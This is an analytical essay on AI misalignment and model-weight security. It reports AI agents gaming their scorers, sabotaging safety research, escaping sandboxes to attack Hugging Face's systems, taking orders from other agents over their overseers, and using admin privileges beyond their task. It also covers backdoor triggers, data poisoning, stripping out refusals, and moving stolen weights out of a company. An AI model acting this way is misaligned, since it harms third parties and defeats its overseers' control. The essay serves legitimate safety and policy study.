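Developers are unlikely to train a model on insecure code by choice. Reward hacking is more worrying because it can arise in ordinary training whenever a task has a loophole. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways too. Anthropic then ran this model in Claude Code on a real codebase to help with safety research, and it tried to sabotage the work, according to Owain Evans, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment, in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. This behavior is closer to pursuing a goal than giving a nasty answer in a chat, because the model had to use its tools against the purpose of its task.

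Other researchers have found effects of varying strength. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after reward hacking on real coding tasks, but they did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose clearly around when models learned to cheat, with no such rise in training runs where the model never learned to cheat.

The same experiments tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction during training that presents the cheating as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but they ended up about as well aligned as models that never did. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found that the technique substantially reduced misalignment, and Anthropic has used it in training its production models. What else a model learns from cheating seems to depend on what the cheating implies about the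 character doing it, just as the effect of the insecure-code experiment's teaching examples depended on what they implied.

*Shallow Beliefs* also describes a failed alternative. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents to believe that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model affirmed this when asked directly, in debates and when people tried to argue it out of the belief. But it still became misaligned when it learned to cheat. This counts against one simple version of the explicit reading, on which developers could find out a model's aims by asking about its beliefs, or change its aims by teaching it better beliefs.

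### Traits in harmless-looking data

Screening the training data may not keep bad tendencies out of the weights. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found one way it can fail, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer containing anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, so it gives no reason to think that such numbers would pass the trait to an unrelated model.

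Later work has made the effect look more fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in small open-weight models. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead. They could not check the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

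The trait also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the model Qwen. At the best rank, 50.4% of its answers then mentioned wolves, up from 8.9% before training. With no system prompt, the same weights mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. When the researchers instead trained the model under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and 0.9% under the Qwen prompt. A preference for an animal is hardly a dangerous goal, but this dependence on the prompt is a clear example of a conditional rule.

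Two studies from late 2026 relate more directly to misalignment. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude write training data that would pass a safety screen but still make a small model misaligned. Claude succeeded after enough practice against the screen, usually by writing fiction or role-play. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned examples that did little by themselves could give a small model a hidden trigger when combined with contrasting clean examples.

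Researchers already knew that such triggers were possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Those models are now old, and the trigger was deliberate. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that triggers can also form without anyone designing them, even when the developer is trying to prevent misalignment.

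Researchers took three remedies for misalignment that work on the standard tests: mixing bad data with good, training on good data afterwards, and presenting the bad behaviour as acceptable. They then added details resembling the bad training data to the test questions. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

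| Model and extra training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about fish or the sea |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% with a coding template |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users requested for a legitimate purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% with a note about preparing a class |
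| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% with a coding template |

The last row is fairly encouraging, since training on harmless chats removed nearly all of the misalignment even with the cue present. Wang and colleagues had also suppressed it on their own tests with about 200 harmless examples. The second row is less encouraging. Without the cue, the misaligned share stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, so a developer who ran only the standard questions would have found nothing wrong.

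Some of the cues were innocuous. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described the model as malicious and evil, a form of inoculation. The model later gave misaligned answers when prompted to be honest or to seek the truth. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not do this when given the same prompts.

### The hundredfold difference

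OpenAI has produced the strongest evidence against treating misaligned goals as a property of the trained model, by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing the setup around them. In July 2026, agents that the company was testing on hacking problems broke out of their isolated computers and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this rate can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt.

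If the agents' destructive behaviour had been a stable tendency, changing the instructions and software should not have made so much difference. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar therefore calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. He notes that OpenAI had deliberately made the prompt and harness permissive to measure what the models could do.

The figure needs care because "can drop" describes a possible result, which may not be typical, and the announcement gives a ratio without the two rates behind it. OpenAI's technical report calls the experiments preliminary, and one passage attributes the result to using the harness from Codex, the company's coding product, instead of ChatGPT's. Neither account separates the effect of the harness from that of the prompt. But even a much smaller effect would be a serious problem for the view that a model has a goal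 and keeps it in every setting.

The technical report also contains evidence for premise 2. OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model that did most of the damage and found that it had probed systems outside its tasks more and more often over one training run. Some of this probing had earned rewards. In one exercise, an agent had to set a post's update time to a particular value on a practice social media site, but the site had no control for this. The agent found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. Training then reinforced this behavior, so the permissive test brought out a habit that earlier training had strengthened.

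### Goals that pass between agents

The agents in the July incident had different tasks and were meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and about 700 later joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% joined. Many of them had impossible tasks and aimed to fool the program that would score their work.

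Aims passed from one agent to another through the board. One agent coordinated much of the early work, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received assignments traceable to it. OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the rest.

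METR used AI models to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The categories overlap, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. Ninety-seven of the agents wanted access to the scoring program or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. So the messages seem to have redirected agents that already wanted to pass the test more often than they gave agents an entirely new goal.

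This partly fits an account in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, which appeared before either investigation. It argues that training models to complete tasks gives them goals at several levels: to succeed at the current task, to repeat the kinds of action that succeeded before, and to gain capabilities that help with success in general. The agents' interest in the scoring program is to be expected if they had the first goal, and the rewarded probing during training supports the second. The self-sacrificing experiments fit less easily. Some of the agents that volunteered thought their own tasks were already lost, but others gave up a remaining chance for the sake of the group.

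OpenAI quotes other agents that read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. METR describes one that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out, but found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Another agent reasoned that it should continue even though the attack was out of scope, because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The refusals are weaker evidence for the influence of context than they look, because OpenAI was running several models at once and an agent that refused may have had different weights from one that joined.

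OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation began as a side effect of training models to work together with an official tool. It is now training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. If that works, models will respond differently to the same message in the same context because their weights have changed.

### A worked example

OpenAI did not publish the two rates, so suppose that an agent attacks outside systems in 2% of runs under a bare test harness and in 0.02% under the production harness. In 10,000 runs, we would expect 200 attacks under the test harness and 2 under the production harness. The weights are the same in both cases, so the production harness would prevent an expected 198 attacks.

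That is a good result for the developer, but it holds only where the production harness is in use. Whoever holds the weights chooses the harness, and so the attack rate. Suppose that outsiders obtain a copy and carry out 1% of 10,000 runs, using a bare harness. Their 100 runs would produce 2 expected attacks, about half the total, because the other 9,900 runs, under the production harness, would produce 1.98.

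The calculation applies an average rate to every run, but agents on the message board can influence one another. If one agent's post persuades hundreds of others to join it, attacks come in clusters, and a rate that a developer measured on agents working alone is weak evidence about agents that can communicate.

A low failure rate is also less reassuring when a model is used heavily. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million uses and makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion uses would include it about a hundred times. They observe that, for a fixed distribution of inputs, the shape of this tail of rare, severe failures is a property of the model. A new harness changes the inputs, so it can also change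 the tail.

### Does the whole pattern belong to the weights?

Defenders of the weights argument have a reply to the hundredfold finding. Both rates in the example follow from the same file. The weights determine what the model does under the production harness, under the bare one and under every other, so the whole conditional pattern is in the weights and travels with them. The sum behind the worked example shows what the reply gets right. If D(c) is how often each context c arises, the overall rate of harm is

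R = Σ D(c) × p(harm | c, θ),

where Σ means adding up over all contexts. The weights supply every value of p. The people who run the model largely decide D.

An instruction in the production prompt to stay within bounds can only help if the model has learned to follow instructions. Part of the hundredfold improvement may therefore be due to earlier training in obedience, which is itself a form of model-level alignment.

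On its own, however, the reply is too broad. Any model that can write a threatening letter on request has a conditional pattern that includes threatening letters, and nobody would call all such models misaligned. The comparisons by Dubiński and colleagues suggest a way to limit which contexts count. Prompts that asked for honesty produced misaligned answers from one version of GPT-4.1 but not from another. Both versions received the same prompts, which did not ask for harm, so the difference in their answers comes from their weights. On this view, a pattern is misaligned if the model pursues unintended outcomes in contexts that a reasonable user might set up without wanting those outcomes.

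The July agents were misaligned by that standard. Their instructions were to break into a particular target program, and nobody had asked them to attack another company. Prompts for autonomous hacking tests are unusual, but security researchers will keep writing them.

The evidence supports the conditional reading of "goal" best. It gives some support to a stable tendency, since training on bad advice changed models' answers across many subjects, but the tendency was uneven and often depended on cues. An explicit aim has the least support. Researchers have found internal features that cause misaligned behaviour, but these look more like characters than objectives. The July agents wrote out plans to pursue an objective, but that objective came from the test they were taking, which was part of their context.

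Premise 2 should therefore claim that the weights determine which aims a model pursues in each context, and that training can lead it to pursue unintended aims even where no one has asked for them. This claim is weaker than the claim that a misaligned model will pursue the same goal wherever it runs. It is also harder to test, because a developer can check only the contexts it thinks to try, and anyone who obtains the weights may run them in others.

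## Public release of weights

According to premise 3, weights can leave their setting without the developer's safeguards. This happens most simply when the developer publishes them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, put the weights of its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). It released the weights of an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Anyone can now run either model in any harness, under any instructions, without Moonshot knowing.

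### What a download includes

A downloaded model comes with its trained refusals and any gaps in knowledge the developer created by excluding dangerous texts from the training data. Developers can also publish filters to run alongside the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch these off.

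The developer can no longer apply customer checks, monitoring or account bans to copies that other people run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that it also can no longer trace a particular misuse to its source or ensure that generated text and images are labelled. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its GLM models, so a company with an interest in openness is admitting these limits.

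The size of the largest models is a partial barrier to misuse. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, a common form of compression. Wen Zhou (问舟, 2026), writing for the Chinese technology site IT Home, concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards can hardly run it. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. But many people pay to use open-weight models hosted by companies, so they need no special hardware of their own. These companies can choose to monitor their customers, though a customer who objects can look for another host.

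### Why nobody can take a release back

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate the difference between hosting a model and publishing it. In April the company updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues report that this model was downloaded over 3 million times a month. If it had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch.

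A rough calculation shows how much harm publishing the weights can add. Suppose that a model causes harm at a steady rate of m per month, and that its developer discovers the problem d months after release. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it at once, the total harm is dm. If the weights are public, the harm continues until defences improve or attackers lose interest. If that happens T months after release, the total harm is Tm. With d = 2 and T = 24, publishing the weights makes the total harm twelve times as large. Late discoveries are likely, because people keep finding better harnesses for existing weights.

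A company that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but no one can recall them after publication. This gives developers a reason to wait while they learn more, and some now offer a model as a service for a time before publishing its weights. The planned gap for Kimi K3 was 11 days. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai postponed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A developer can still change its release plans if a test during the gap goes badly.

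### How little retraining removes a refusal

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues against restricting open models but accepts that their refusals are weak. He cites a 2024 experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, compromised a model's safety training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to defeat safeguards. An attacker may not need to train the model themselves. Casper and colleagues note that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and many have shared the modified versions.

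Further training can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that a hospital or bank may do this without noticing when it trains a model on its own harmless documents.

The consequences grow with the model's knowledge. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, before and after removing their refusals. They defined a model's effective dangerous capability as

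E = a × c,

where a is the share of questions about hazardous biology that it answers correctly and c is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The "safety gap" is the rise in E when someone removes the refusals. Suppose that removal raises c from 5% to 95% in every model and leaves a alone. A small model that answers 40% of the questions correctly then has a gap of 0.36, and a large one that answers 80% has a gap of 0.72. Dombrowski and colleagues did find that the gap widened as the models got larger.

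These models are old, and their knowledge scores came from multiple-choice questions. The laboratory trial described earlier gives reason to doubt that a model that scores well on such questions is equally good at giving practical help. Refusals are still weak in current models, though. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% after a simple manipulation.

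Gomes objects that closed models have the same weakness. The 2024 experiment worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI kept closed but let customers fine-tune for a fee. He is right that withholding weights does not solve the problem by itself. But a company that sells fine-tuning can see the customer's examples, test the resulting model before giving the customer access and close the account afterwards, and it can't do any of this once the weights are public.

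### Tamper resistance

If refusals come out so easily, a developer might try to build in something sturdier. The tamper resistance of a set of weights is the amount of retraining it takes to remove a safeguard or restore a missing ability:

R(θ) = min cost(m), over all m in M

Here M is the set of all methods that would succeed, and "min" is the lowest cost among them. A developer can try only some of these methods before release, so it may overestimate the lowest cost and underestimate the best capability score. Both errors make a model look safer than it is.

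Safeguards that developers add late in training tend to resist tampering poorly because the model has already learned what they are meant to block. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, which fits the earlier finding that safety training mostly suppresses abilities. They also say that enough retraining can undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is therefore to make tampering slow and expensive.

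The most successful approach so far is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, with 6.9 billion weights each, and for some of them filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the pre-training data. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models held up well against up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, about as much as a few thousand books. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards added after pre-training. The filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities and used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

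The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes curating and filtering training data as currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove after release. Some other safeguards can be removed with a few dozen fine-tuning examples.

Filtering has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. In the terms of premise 1, a harness can supply some of what the weights lack. The filter also removed many harmless documents, and nobody yet knows whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, need much stricter filtering.

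Casper and colleagues also conclude from several studies that filtering is durable when it removes a whole area of science, but that it has not produced durable safeguards for narrower scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxicity and refusing harmful requests. The most durable protection in published weights is therefore a lack of ability. Filtering does much less to make a model's good behaviour hard to remove, and premise 2 is about behaviour.

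Hacking ability is particularly hard to filter out because a model learns to attack software partly by learning to write and repair it. A developer that removed everything useful to an attacker would also remove much of what programmers want.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used the resources of a leading laboratory to retrain the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking.

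The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its threshold for "high" capability in both subjects. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time, but it did not advance much beyond them. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish.

The test was unusually thorough, but its results depend on the methods and rival models available in mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues also found one version of data filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, according to Casper and colleagues, who suggest that success depends on the details of how a developer filters. Developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing they used to do it, which makes it hard to work out why one filter succeeds and another fails.

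### Kimi K3

The UK and US governments tested Kimi K3 while its weights were still private. Moonshot launched the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and announced that the weights would follow by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found it well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June.

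One test gave the models 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and asked them to turn each into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, including partial credit. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 flaws, and K3 on none.

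Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got to step 11, K3 to step 17 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The four models that had done so earlier were all closed.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own, once someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying during the tests. But the simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, because it had a deliberately built route to the end, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the evaluators could run.

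Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on its test of long cyber operations at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and K3 has now solved some too. Irregular still found the closed models much more reliable on the hardest tasks.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. During this work, Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced this ability to security-related text in the training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, removed both for the open release, and kept the general programming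 tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's figures for two other open-weight models.

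| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model still gained 47.7 percentage points over K3, compared with the 57.2 it would have gained without them, so they cancelled only about a sixth of the increase. This may be partly because Moonshot started from a finished model that already contained a good deal of security knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues started from scratch. The rest of the gain probably came from better programming in general, as one would expect if attack and repair use the same skills.

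Developers rarely publish comparisons like this, and it would be useful if others did. But Moonshot designed the test and ran it on its own model. Nothing in Maier's account suggests that the company measured how much retraining on security data would restore the missing 9.5 points, which determines whether the removal protects anyone from a determined attacker. The comparison also covered only hacking.

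### The case for publishing anyway

Every argument so far concerns how dangerous an open model is, whereas defenders of open release ask about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor should

1. identify a specific threat, including who would carry it out and how
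2. estimate the risk that already exists without open models
3. describe the existing defences
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk
5. judge how easily society could defend against the addition
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied this to studies of several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found that there was not enough research at the time to establish the marginal risk of open models.

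Kimi K3.1 Pro passes this procedure, at least for hacking. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored higher on Moonshot's test, so an attacker who already had it would seem to gain little from Kimi. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes freely available models as already extremely useful for various kinds of offensive hacking, and withholding one more model would not take that ability away from attackers.

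Gomes argues that restriction can increase danger by moving people from services that someone can audit to places nobody monitors. He adds that most countries cannot train leading models. A survey he cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those have the chips AI needs. For the rest, downloading weights is one of the few ways to avoid depending on foreign companies.

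The point about dependence is well supported, but the evidence for displacement is more indirect. It consists largely of chip smuggling and employees using chatbots their companies have banned. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not that a laboratory makes attacks more likely by keeping a dangerous model to itself. Gomes proposes building checks into chips so that a computer could verify what it was running, no matter who held the weights. If that worked, an important external safeguard would still apply wherever the weights went. He acknowledges that older chips would lack these checks and that the approach poses a risk to civil liberties.

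Defenders of computer systems also benefit from open models, which they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines without sending confidential data to another company. Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the July attack on its own systems. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models help people check old software that seldom gets a security review. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that defenders should have AI agents that can attack, because filtering and safety training fail against attackers who control open weights. If this is right, removing hacking data from an open model may hurt honest users more than attackers, who can put the ability back.

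Most of this debate is about misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That describes the evidence fairly, and closed models have misbehaved too, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But there are reasons to expect that publishing weights does increase the risk. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A company that finds this behavior in a hosted model can retrain it and replace every copy, but Moonshot can no longer do that with K3.

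### When an open model reaches a new level

The idea of marginal risk also explains when release is most dangerous. Let A be the ability that attackers can already get from public models and other tools, and a the ability of a new open model. If h(x) is the expected yearly harm when attackers have ability x, the release adds

h(max(a, A)) − h(A).

When a is below A, the release adds no harm, which is the argument for publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. When a is above A, the release adds harm, possibly a lot even if the model is only slightly better. For example, a model that gets an attacker through 31 steps of a 32-step attack may be nearly harmless, while one that also completes the last step may do serious harm.

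The formula shows why judging releases one at a time can miss their combined effect. Each release that exceeds A becomes part of the new A, against which the next developer measures its model. If ten releases in a row each raise the expected harm by 1%, every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, even though the total rises by more than 10%.

Much also depends on what counts as A. Moonshot's stated principle is that its open weights should not extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and by its account K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But attackers can use a closed model's abilities only as far as its safeguards let them. In tests at Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards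 in 64% to 100% of attempts and never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques, so an independent tester might find a smaller difference. If the result is even roughly right, a closed model adds much less to A than an open model with the same ability.

GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent example of a new level of capability. In July, K3 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 browser flaws. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own and that it significantly increased what malicious hackers could do. They noted that defenders could also use it.

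Someone else would probably have published a similar model before long, so a single release may add harm only until then. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models it tested in mid-2026 matched closed ones from 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A few months can still be valuable to defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish, and at first gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that it was used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became available to attackers. These discoveries protect people only once someone has fixed the flaws and users have installed the fixes.

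## Theft of weights and copying through outputs

A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose them to a thief. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 paper from the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights more than anything else an AI company owns. They combine the results of the computing power, the training data and the researchers' improvements to the method. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copied the weights of such a model would have it without needing the computing power, data or research required to reproduce it.

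Stealing the weights also lets a thief avoid the company's filters and monitoring, which still apply to someone using a stolen password. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of that document, describes how contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform in April 2026 and obtained a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. They had access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had accessed the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have disabled the copy.

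### How long the file takes to move

The time needed to send a file of weights over a network is

T = 8Nb / r,

where N is the number of weights, b is the number of bytes that store each one, and r is the speed of the connection in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second it takes 800,000 seconds, a little over 9 days.

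| File | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, half a byte each | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| 1 trillion weights, one byte each | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 2.8 trillion weights, two bytes each (one of Moonshot's open models) | 12.4 hours | 52 days |

The slower speed, 10 megabits per second, is 1% of a gigabit connection, so it is a reasonable guess at what a thief would use to hide among ordinary traffic. A company that limits outgoing data to such speeds gives its staff days to notice a transfer. The limit need not disturb customers much if they receive only text, because 10 megabits per second carries some 300,000 tokens a second at about four bytes per token. Images and video need far more. RAND points out that commercial models have to stay online, so a company can't simply disconnect the computers that hold them.

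Compression shortens all these times. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that it makes smuggling weights out of a data centre a more serious risk. A thief may also accept a greater loss of quality from compression than paying customers would. Network limits do not stop someone who can copy the file to a portable drive and walk out. RAND recommends letting most staff use the weights only through interfaces that resist copying, because few tasks require reading the whole file.

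In its August report, Anthropic lists ten protections for weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access, and a list of the only programs allowed to run. rud.is notes that the public version withholds caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

### Which thieves companies can keep out

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and asked them which kinds of attacker could carry out which kinds of attack. It used their answers to develop five security levels, each corresponding to a stronger attacker, which researchers and companies now use as a common scale. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. At level 3 it can withstand cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and at level 5 it can withstand a government that has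 made it a priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal for putting level 5 into practice, describes the attackers at that level as years ahead of the publicly known state of the art.

Anthropic announced a new security standard alongside Claude Opus 4 in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). According to rud.is, the standard covers cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that attack through previously unknown flaws. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that neither it nor any other frontier developer meets the higher bar of protecting against the excluded groups. This puts Anthropic at roughly level 3, except that its standard leaves out some insiders that level 3 should cover. Google DeepMind claimed level 2 in 2025.

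The companies have not promised to do much better soon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 once a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic itself commits only to protections at least as strong as its present ones for the weapons threat, and to ambitious security research projects for automated research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company used to treat such measures as its own commitments, and now argues that some of them make sense only if competitors match them.

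A company may be unable to reach the top level on its own. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account of Anthropic's change of policy, cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will require help from national security agencies. Members of the RAND team have since proposed a national effort to reach level 5, in an essay for the think tank IFP.

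Despite these weaknesses, confirmed losses are rare. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. The leaks involved a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Since then there seems to have been no publicly confirmed theft of a leading company's closed weights. This is only mildly reassuring, since a spy agency with a stolen model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might never find out.

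Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. It is adding computing power from several providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. Its efforts to stop people misusing its models through ordinary accounts also make theft more attractive, because stealing the weights becomes the easiest way to get the model without restrictions.

### What a thief still needs

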